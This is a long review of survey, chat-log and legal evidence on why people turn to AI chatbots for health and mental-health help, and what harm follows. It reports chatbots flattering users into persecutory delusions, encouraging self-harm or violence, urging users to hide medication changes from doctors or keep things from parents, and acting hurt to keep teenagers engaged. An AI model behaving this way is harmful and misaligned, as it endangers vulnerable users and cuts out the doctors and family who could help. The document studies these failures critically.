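KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Of these, 32% had used AI for health information in the past year, and 36% of those users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. The survey included only 458 such users, so the margin of error for the 36% figure is six percentage points either way.

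| Survey | What people said | Period | Share of AI health users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Too embarrassed to talk to a person | Past 30 days | 18% | About 5% at most |
| KFF | More comfortable looking up health topics privately (major reason) | Past year | 36% | About 12% |
| Pew Research Center | Wanted information they were uncomfortable talking about | Ever | About 53% | 18% |

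Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. Someone who is too embarrassed to talk to a person avoids the conversation, but a woman who is only uncomfortable talking about her bladder may look it up and still tell her doctor. A man who prefers to look things up privately may only want to avoid being overheard at work. The surveys also cover different periods, so a single question about piles two years ago counts in Pew's survey but not in West Health's.

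All three figures may be too low, because admitting embarrassment can itself be embarrassing. But most people answered on a screen, and research on computer forms suggests they would be franker that way than with an interviewer.

### Speed, cost and access

In all three surveys, far more people wanted quick answers than wanted to avoid an awkward conversation. The table shows the percentage of people using AI for health who gave each reason. Pew's figures are converted from percentages of all adults.

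| Reason | West Health | Pew Research Center | KFF (major reasons only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 71% | 82% | 65% |
| Cost | 27% did not want to pay for a visit, 14% could not | 65% wanted free or cheap information | 19% could not afford a visit |
| Access | 21% had no time for an appointment, 16% could not reach a provider | Not asked | 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment |
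| Embarrassment, discomfort or privacy | 18% | 53% | 36% |

In West Health's survey, embarrassment was about as common a reason for using AI as being unable to reach a doctor. In KFF's survey, privacy was nearly twice as common a reason as cost. Among the recent users West Health surveyed, 21% said a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Some of them may now expect judgement because they have already experienced it.

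People could give several reasons, which can be hard to separate. A teenager may want an answer about a rash tonight because he can't face a week of dreading the appointment. The answers also depend on what choices people have. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Someone with no doctor has nobody to feel embarrassed in front of, so a friendlier clinic would not help much.

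### Visits made and visits skipped

Most people who asked AI about their physical health later saw a professional, but most who asked about their mental health did not. KFF found that 58% of the first group and 42% of the second followed up. (The same two numbers appear the other way round in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a news release that gives the shares who did not follow up.)

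Young adults were less likely than users overall to see a professional after asking AI about their physical health. In KFF's survey, 36% of adults under 30 had asked, and 21% had asked and then not seen anyone. That is nearly six in ten young users, compared with about four in ten users of all ages. Many young people have minor complaints that do not need a doctor, but they are also the group that most often cannot get or afford an appointment.

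West Health's survey is more useful for judging what the chatbot changed, because it asked recent users whether the AI's answers had led them to skip seeing a healthcare provider they would otherwise have seen. Of those users, 14% said yes, while 84% still saw a provider. West Health puts the 14% at roughly 14 million people. That seems inconsistent with its estimate that about 66 million adults have used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

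The 14% corresponds to the people in the earlier invented example who would have seen a pharmacist or doctor if they hadn't used the chatbot. It excludes those who would never have gone. A skipped visit is not necessarily a loss. If a chatbot correctly tells someone his cold will pass, he avoids a morning in a waiting room. In the same survey, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% said it made them more confident about talking to a provider.

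None of these published results shows whether embarrassed users skipped more visits than other users. Based on West Health's totals, anywhere from none to more than three quarters of the embarrassed users could have skipped a visit. West Health already has the data to narrow this down by cross-tabulating the two answers.

### How often users check the answer

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people on the research platform Prolific where they had looked for health information in the past year and what they did with it. Only 63 had used a chatbot.

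| Source | Users | Checked the information elsewhere | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

These people checked chatbots' advice much less often than search engines', but they also acted on it less often, which Yun and Bickmore describe as caution. People who don't intend to follow advice have little reason to check it. People also used chatbots more than health websites for diet and fitness, and fewer asked chatbots about symptoms, so wrong answers may have mattered less.

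Of the 132 descriptions of how people checked search results, 40 involved a health professional. There were only 16 descriptions for chatbot answers, and all involved other websites, publications or podcasts. If this pattern held in a larger group, even careful chatbot users would often check an answer without anyone else learning of their problem.

Only twelve people checked, too few to give a reliable rate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 31%. The survey also dates from May 2024, when chatbots made more mistakes and fewer people used them for health. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of American adults used AI for health information at least monthly by May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. Among these regular users, 69% were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, compared with 51% of other adults. KFF asked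 how often people verified what they read on social media, but not what they read from AI, so the poll cannot show whether confident users check less.

Some people use chatbots without trusting them. In West Health's survey, a third of recent users trusted AI health information, a third distrusted it and the rest were neutral. Only 4% strongly trusted it to be accurate.

### Keeping problems from friends and family

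The national surveys covered embarrassment and privacy but not the wish to avoid burdening other people. For people with serious mental health problems, that wish may be the more common reason to choose AI.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) collected 3.3 million Reddit posts from communities about mental health and AI, used software to find 2,008 that mentioned both AI and severe distress, and read 230 closely. They then used these posts to design a survey for American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently had mental health problems. Of the 202 participants, 51.5% had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

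| Reason for using AI | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
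| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

At least 22% of participants must have said they used AI to avoid burdening others without also saying that they had no one to trust. One of them, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks without troubling anyone. About half the participants had a therapist. They presumably did not mind troubling the therapist during a session, but getting help with a panic attack between sessions can mean disturbing a husband or friend.

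It is less certain that interpersonal reasons mattered more than access. When participants chose their most important reason, 49.0% chose one that the researchers classed as interpersonal and 18.8% chose one about access. But the list had four interpersonal reasons and only two about access, so the interpersonal reasons averaged about 12% each and the access reasons about 9%. One of the four interpersonal reasons was that nobody they trusted was available at that moment, which is also partly about access.

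Recruitment also favoured people already in care. One way to qualify was to have had symptoms of, or treatment for, a condition that a healthcare professional had diagnosed, and 94.6% of participants had received a diagnosis at some point. People too ashamed to have ever seen a doctor could qualify in other ways, such as by reporting suicidal thoughts, but few of them took part. The survey is therefore good evidence that patients keep things from the people around them, but it provides little evidence about people who confide in no one.

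The fear of being a burden may often be mistaken. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenienced the helpers would feel. A woman who takes every bad night to a chatbot never finds out that her sister would have been glad to hear from her. Varadarajan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Zhao and Epley did not study people in crisis, and some families do resent being asked. One participant expected to have to make themselves useful in return for emotional support.

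Some people feared practical consequences. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that a disclosure could lead to a hospital stay, leaving nobody to look after him. Confiding in a chatbot removes that worry for the moment, but it does not arrange care for the husband.

### Similar benefits, but more harm for people with suicidal thoughts

Most participants (74.8%) said their conversations with AI were helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% said the conversations were harmful or made things worse that often. Participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others.

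People with suicidal thoughts also reported more harm. The clearest difference (d = 0.57) was in what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour, where the AI encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. They also relied on AI more (d = 0.47), had more harmful or destabilising experiences (d = 0.42) and were more attached to a particular AI (d = 0.35). They scored slightly higher on bad outcomes such as feeling more alone, but the uncertainty range for that difference extended to zero.

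Overall, 54.0% had encountered at least one kind of harm-facilitating behaviour from the AI. The share was 66.7% among people who had thought about killing themselves, and 90.5% (19 of 21) among those who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. These figures do not show how often the AI behaved this way, since one occasion in a year may have been enough to count.

The survey asked about everything at once, so it cannot show what came first or establish that chatbots make suicidal people worse. Someone who talks to a chatbot about dying gives it more chances to respond badly than someone who complains about work. A person in despair may also remember bad replies better, or take a clumsy reply as agreement that life is hopeless. The amount of use does not seem to explain the pattern, because people who used AI more often for emotional support did not report more of this behaviour.

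A small group had less protection than the average participant. About one in six participants said AI was the only support they used for their mental health, and 70% of those had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is only about 23 people. The survey cannot show whether AI had replaced other support for them or they had none to begin with.

Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations at 4.46 out of 5 for importance, respectful pushback at 4.21 and emotional warmth at 3.99, the lowest of seven qualities. Sycophancy, which 73.8% had experienced, was more closely linked to bad outcomes than any other behaviour. But people in Naveed and Fain's study rated a chatbot that maintained its position as less respectful than the flattering ones. People may like the idea of pushback but dislike receiving it, or they may want it more in a crisis than in a discussion about the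 working week.

### What people in danger want a chatbot to do

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to, then to rank six possible responses from most to least appropriate. Three responses showed crisis resources or connected the user to a person straight away. The other three kept the conversation going, for example by asking a few questions before suggesting anything.

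The most popular response was to acknowledge what the user had said and then show standard crisis resources. Respondents were split on connecting the user to a person immediately, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% last.

To compare groups, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the three resource or handoff responses from the average rank of the three conversational ones. The result can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources or a handoff. This preference was weakest among the people most likely to need a handoff. The score was +1.30 for people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for people with such thoughts and +0.07 for people with two or more signs of risk.

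But a score near zero means that people at high risk had no clear preference on average, and many of them may still have wanted a person. The score also combines seeing a helpline number with speaking to a counsellor. Someone who has seen the same number a dozen times may rank it low because it is useless to them, yet still be glad to speak to a counsellor. Participants also judged what was appropriate for an imaginary user, which may differ from what they would accept themselves in a crisis.

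### Referrals to professionals and to friends

In the survey, 89.1% of people had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and 97.9% of those people thought it should. But people who had seen this suggestion more often were not clearly more likely to say that they had contacted a professional after a conversation (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no difference) or contacted someone they trusted (0.91).

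Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with having contacted a trusted person, with an odds ratio of 2.00 and a range of uncertainty from 1.34 to 3.49. If 20% of people would contact someone without the suggestion, doubling the odds would raise that to about 33%. These suggestions were even more strongly linked to contacting a professional than the suggestion to contact a professional was.

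The finding is attractive, because it points to a way of bringing a person back that does not depend on a helpline. But it is an association, and several things besides the chatbot's advice could produce it:

- A man who mentions his brother gives the chatbot someone to suggest, and he also has a brother to ring. Someone with no family gets neither the suggestion nor the contact.
- The survey covered a whole year. Some people may have rung a friend first and talked to the chatbot about it later.
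- People who did contact a friend may remember the advice better than people who ignored it.
- Chatbots probably suggest professional help most often to people in the worst state, who may find it hardest to pick up a phone. This could hide a real benefit of professional referrals.

The researchers adjusted their comparisons of AI behaviour and outcomes for distress, suicidal thoughts and how much people used AI, but they do not list an adjustment for whether people had a friend to call. The result for professional referrals is also imprecise because very few people had never seen a referral. The true odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.86. The strongest predictor of contacting a professional was already having a therapist (odds ratio 2.33).

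*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported ringing a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot repeatedly told them to. One became frustrated with the repeated advice and went to bed.

However, 20% sought professional care after the conversation and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One person used the chatbot to get through the night until they could ring their regular therapist in the morning. The researchers see the chatbot in such cases as a bridge to other people. But more than half of the participants had never tried a helpline before, so they may have been unlikely to ring one whatever the chatbot said. The participants had also all recovered enough to spend 45 minutes writing about the experience, so their outcomes were probably better than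 average for people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

### When family and friends are part of the problem

In 40% of the accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected, the crisis began with another person, for example an unfaithful partner or a fight with the family. One participant's only support was the boyfriend they were having trouble with. Embarrassment plays little part in a case like that. The people who would normally notice that something was wrong had caused it, and a handoff to a family member would have made matters worse.

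The same applies to people who have not told their families that they are gay or transgender. One of the 53 participants was distressed about being LGBTQ+, was not out to family or friends and lived in what they called a homophobic area. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, and let them explain their answers in their own words. One respondent had asked a chatbot how their sexual orientation might change after a gender transition, because they were still in the closet at the time. A lesbian in a rural, religious area expected better information about being non-binary from a chatbot than from anyone she met in daily life.

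LGBTQ+ people in this survey used chatbots less than others did, the opposite of what one would expect from such stories. Across 15 situations involving health or relationships, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one, although the range of uncertainty just includes no difference. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the gap could easily change in a larger survey. Only a third of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents. These results are a reason not to assume that the people who face the most judgement are the most drawn to chatbots. Many respondents had friends they would rather ask, and some objected to AI altogether.

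LGBTQ+ respondents considered the most intimate question among the least suitable for a chatbot. Only 12% had asked AI for tips on preparing for a new sexual experience or said they would, compared with an average of 39% for the other relationship questions. If embarrassment were the only reason people turned to AI, they should have been more willing to ask it this question than most others. One respondent said the idea felt gross. Like Alsaad and colleagues' finding about symptoms of serious mental illness, this result suggests that on some subjects people want to be understood more than they want to avoid being judged.

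Conversation can also be hard work for autistic people, but there is little evidence on them. Varadarajan and colleagues included posts from a Reddit community about autism, but their survey did not ask whether participants were autistic.

### Late at night

Many people in Ajmani and colleagues' study turned to a chatbot when nobody else was awake. In all, 32% said they had no access to a professional or a peer at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. A clinician the researchers interviewed pointed out that crises can happen outside office hours. The researchers also cite evidence that suicide attempts peak between midnight and three in the morning.

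It is hard to tell whether people turn to AI at that hour because they are embarrassed or because nobody else is available. About as many participants (33%) feared judgement from the people they might have asked, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. These shares are much lower than the 53.0% and 62.4% in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, probably because people here wrote down their reasons unprompted instead of ticking them on a list. A list reminds people of reasons they might not have thought of and makes those reasons easier to admit. Unlike in that survey, more participants mentioned fear of judgement than not wanting to be a burden, but the difference was only about four people.

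Participants rated how available each source of help was in a crisis on a five-point scale. They gave family and friends fairly high scores, but chatbots scored higher. Some people with plenty of support may still use a chatbot because they don't want to wake a friend at three in the morning, even one who would happily talk in the evening.

Some people withheld information even from the chatbot. One wanted to know about her own symptoms but asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. A chatbot can answer that question in general terms, but it may not detect that the user is asking about herself.

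### Feeling judged, and feeling understood

For some people, the relief of talking to a machine has little to do with how others actually behave. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support. All gave interviews, and some also kept diaries for four weeks or joined focus groups. One participant felt judged by any real person, even someone they knew was not judging them, but felt no shame with the chatbot. Another knew their loved ones would never see them as a burden, but still did not want to be one. Reassurance from a kind doctor or friend may do little to help someone who already believes it and still feels ashamed.

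Many of the 18 participants started with work emails or university assignments and drifted into talking about their relationships, without intending to avoid anyone. One could not remember how it began and noticed only when a conversation upset them. People like this may never decide whom to ask, which is the first of the four steps between a question and help. A warning shown when someone signs up for a chatbot or looks for a therapist online would come at the wrong time for them.

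Participants also valued being heard, and described a listener that never got tired and helped them put feelings into words. But several complained that the chatbot agreed with everything, and they had given it standing instructions not to flatter them. One felt that its constant questions made them spiral, until a human therapist helped them sort the matter out. Another said they wished they had a person to talk to and would not want anyone else to be in their position. This participant used the chatbot as a last resort, which a survey would miss if it recorded only use and satisfaction.

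### Embarrassed about using AI

Some people who turn to AI for emotional support are embarrassed to admit it, like the students who feared that others would look down on them for using it. One of Ajmani and colleagues' participants had used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, to get out of bed on bad days. It had helped, but the participant was too embarrassed to say so. In Hobbs and colleagues' survey, one respondent said they would immediately leave a partner who used AI to manage their relationship.

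This embarrassment may keep people from telling a doctor or relative what the chatbot has said. A patient might spend a month asking AI whether to stop his medication, and his psychiatrist can correct bad advice only if he mentions it. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants with suicidal thoughts judged themselves more harshly for using AI (d = 0.33), as did younger participants. The researchers advise clinicians to ask patients about AI without making them ashamed of using it, since fear of judgement is one reason patients turn to it.

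Many users feel no shame about relying on AI. When Varadarajan and colleagues showed participants short descriptions of people who relied on AI, many recognised the reasons for using it but rejected the self-loathing. One wrote that they did not hate themselves for needing it. A safeguard that treats every user as addicted or ashamed would annoy these people and might put them off.

### Privacy from people and privacy from companies

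Users often call chatbots private when they mean that nobody they know is listening. In Hobbs and colleagues' survey, some respondents valued this so much that they discussed with AI things they hid from everyone else, while others refused to mention their identity to it. One transgender man who otherwise liked AI avoided the subject because he feared leaving a record that the government might use to track transgender people. People who are not out have the most to gain from a listener with no connection to their families, but a leaked record could also harm them most.

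Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had typed diagnoses, accounts of trauma and details of their finances into chatbots. One said that anyone who logged into their chatbots could find all their deepest fears. American law does not protect what people tell a chatbot as it does what patients tell a clinician, and a court can order a company to hand over the conversations. Participants who knew more about this were not reliably more careful. One reasoned that companies would use their data anyway, so they might as well get some advice in return.

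The national surveys show a similar mix of worry and use. In KFF's survey from early 2026, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Still, 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of those who had done so were worried about privacy. Pew found that 29% of people who used chatbots for health were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Many people evidently disclose medical information despite privacy concerns, though those concerns may lead them to withhold the most important details.

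### People the studies missed

The polls by Pew, KFF and Gallup represent the adult population, but they provide little information about the few people in most danger. The smaller studies reached people in more danger by recruiting those who already used AI for support. This leaves out people who gave up on chatbots after one bad experience, people who were too ashamed to ask even a machine, and people who asked a relative and got good help. Without these groups, nobody can work out from the interviews how much more likely an embarrassed person is to choose AI.

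All of these studies were also limited to adults, although teenagers may have the most to hide from the adults around them. In Pew's survey, only 17% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. Older people may also hide falls or illness so as not to worry their children, but the smaller studies included few people of that age. Only one of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 participants was over 55, and only one of Hobbs and colleagues' 73.

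Self-reports are also weakest on the question that matters most here, which is whether the AI noticed signs of trouble. People can say that a chatbot calmed them down, but they may not know that it missed a warning sign. Someone who took bad advice and came to no harm may remember the advice as good. Neither Varadarajan and colleagues nor Ajmani and colleagues collected the conversations, so they could not check whether an AI that "helped" had noticed what a doctor or a friend would have.

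## Chat records, legal complaints and case reports from systems in use

A record of a real conversation, unlike a survey answer, shows what the user typed, what the chatbot replied and in what order. A doctor who reads it can find a warning sign the chatbot missed and see where a question about side effects turned into a plan to stop taking tablets.

Researchers and the public get these records in four main ways:

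- Companies analyse their own traffic. This covers all kinds of users, but the company decides what to count and outsiders cannot check the conversations.
- Users or their families donate chats, mostly after something has gone wrong.
- Lawyers quote chats in court complaints, choosing passages that help their client.
- Users describe their chats in public posts, for example on Reddit.

A log can show that the chatbot recommended a doctor, but not whether the user went, unless she comes back and mentions it.

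### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

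The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first figure to 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside experts to review the guides, and used a system that flags conversations. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change substantially. It also warns that a system that catches a useful share of rare cases will raise some false alarms.

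Invented error rates can illustrate the effect on the estimate. If the system flags 0.15% of all users and catches 80% of those who show signs of suicidal planning, the true share of users who show these signs is about 0.19% with no false alarms. It is about 0.125% if the system wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, and only about 0.06% if it wrongly flags one in 1,000. OpenAI's post does not give the system's error rates or say whether the estimate allows for them.

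The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs. A man who asks how children cope after losing a father may not count, and neither may someone who asks about herself in the third person, as one of Ajmani and colleagues' participants did. (The figure for messages includes implicit signs, so the two columns measure slightly different things.)

Based on this weekly figure, the share of people affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people had these conversations every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The upper figure assumes that the same population used ChatGPT all year. The weekly estimate is also more than a year old, and the models have changed since.

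These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because someone who types that he wants to die may get a good answer and call his brother.

### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, worked with colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere on a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to hand over their moral judgements, or lead them to let the AI make personal decisions for them. The analysis had four steps:

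1. A small Claude model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three risks, and also rated how vulnerable the user seemed.
3. Where a risk was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that it had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.
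4. Software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries, which let the researchers study patterns without reading people's private chats.

About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, the model detected signs that users had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. About one conversation in 300 came from a user who seemed severely vulnerable.

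Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software. People often find relationships and health embarrassing to discuss, but the researchers did not measure embarrassment. These subjects also involve more personal judgements than software does, which could explain the difference in risk.

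One group of severe cases involved beliefs about persecution. Users presented a technical glitch or a colleague's behaviour as evidence that someone was watching them, and Claude agreed, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Some asked whether they were crazy. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, the users' suspicions grew into beliefs about conspiracies involving relatives, employers or intelligence services. Claude rarely or inconsistently questioned these beliefs or suggested seeing a professional.

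In these conversations, the user was often the only person who could have noticed the problem, and few did. A sister who heard the first suspicion might have pointed out that everyone's phone had lost its signal that day. Most users who adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it at the end of the conversation. Some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

User ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted a false belief. People who had acted against their values were less satisfied, probably because they already regretted it.

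The risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. One possibility they consider is that people grew more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, which would make vulnerable users more visible even if their number had not changed.

The rates are approximate. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that allows a lot of disagreement. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude. The rates cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted users in a week and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations.

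### Logs from 19 people with delusions

Donated logs let researchers follow the same person for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

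The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might say and used a language model to apply them to every message. The model marked 15.5% of users' messages as delusional and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings. Sycophancy was very common, but the researchers' definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does.

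Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about one in ten. It encouraged violent thoughts after a third of the 82 messages about violence towards other people.

These counts are more reliable than most in the study because two researchers read every message the software had flagged in these two categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. False alarms on this scale are also a reason to treat OpenAI's estimate with caution. Nobody read all the unflagged messages, so it is unknown how many the software missed.

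Many of these users had little in common with someone too embarrassed to see a doctor. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories about topics such as faster-than-light travel, and two felt they had to tell the media, scientists or the security services about their discoveries. A man who believes he has solved physics may tell everyone he knows, so his family may notice that something is wrong long before they learn how much the chatbot has encouraged him.

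Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. The researchers accounted for how far into the conversation the message appeared, but they could not tell from the logs whether such messages prolonged conversations, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and say that they love it.

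Moore and colleagues also describe two clinical studies. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Pierre and colleagues described one patient's delusions in detail. A psychiatrist can judge a patient's state better than software can, but can record only what the patient or someone else reveals, so patients who hide their chatbot use will be missing from the notes.

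### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or invented character over many conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) describes what Reddit users who appeared to be teenagers wrote about these chatbots. The researchers started with 895,600 posts and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Many were about Character.AI, and others were about Replika or ChatGPT.

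The posts suggest how a lack of embarrassment might lead to reliance. Users were first drawn to chatbots because nobody was watching. One could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge them, and another found it less awkward to try out new pronouns with a chatbot than with a person. Users then disclosed things they had trouble saying elsewhere. One found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone.

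Other users described how regular use of the chatbot affected them. One said it provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another used it almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A third had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable.

Some chatbots also acted upset when a user was about to leave. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it was not real. Using a chatbot had removed the teenager's fear of being judged, but they now felt pressure not to let it down.

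However, the evidence for the sequence from relief to disclosure to reliance comes from different people's posts. The 3,930 posts had 3,523 authors, so few authors wrote more than one. The researchers did not follow anyone over time. Loneliness could also cause a teenager both to confide in a chatbot and to become dependent on it. Some teenagers turned to chatbots for reasons other than embarrassment. They could get support at once, without asking a parent's permission or waiting for an appointment.

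The search also gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the software that chose quotations prioritised subjects such as dependence and difficulty stopping. The study therefore cannot show how common reliance is. Software also classified posters as teenagers using clues such as mentions of exams and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct and it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts, but nobody verified the posters' real ages.

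### Conversations that came to light after a death

One of the 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. This person believed that the AI was conscious, that they were being watched and that OpenAI was committing genocide. The log runs up to the death, so someone else must have handed it over. The log records what the chatbot said, but not what relatives had noticed beforehand or whether they knew about the conversations.

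Moore and colleagues also mention the suicides of two American teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, 14, used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, used ChatGPT. The deaths brought public attention to the risk that a child may confide in a chatbot. Both companies later announced changes to their products, but those changes do not establish what caused the deaths.

A more recent case concerns Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*, her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication without medical supervision and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence, because ChatGPT allegedly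 designed a schedule for coming off the drug.

If the allegation about hiding the changes is true, this case is a direct example of a chatbot weakening oversight, because a doctor who knew about the plan could have told her how dangerous it was. The allegation would still not prove that she turned to ChatGPT out of embarrassment, since a patient may also hide a plan because she expects her doctor to forbid it.

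The suit gives only one side's account. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had tested the allegation that stopping the drug contributed to her death. Her parents would need to establish, among other things, what ChatGPT told her, whether she followed it, and whether she would have stopped the drug anyway. The full conversations could show what ChatGPT told her, but the other two questions also require medical records and evidence about her life offline.

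Two other men's cases led to similar suits. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports one. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes the other, in which the plaintiff's side alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment. A survivor can explain why he asked a chatbot and what he would otherwise have done, though he has a financial interest in the answer.

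### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. The states also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties.

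The allegation most relevant to oversight comes from Arizona, which claims in its suit that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This would be worse than failing to suggest telling a parent, because a teenager who was already reluctant would have the chatbot's support for staying silent.

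OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for young people, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it wants industry-wide policies. It also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures make heavy use look unusual, but they do not refute Arizona's allegation. If one teenager in 100 talked to ChatGPT for five hours a day, that would add only three minutes to the average.

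Florida had already sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in June. Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If such a case reaches trial, internal documents that outside researchers would not otherwise see could become public.

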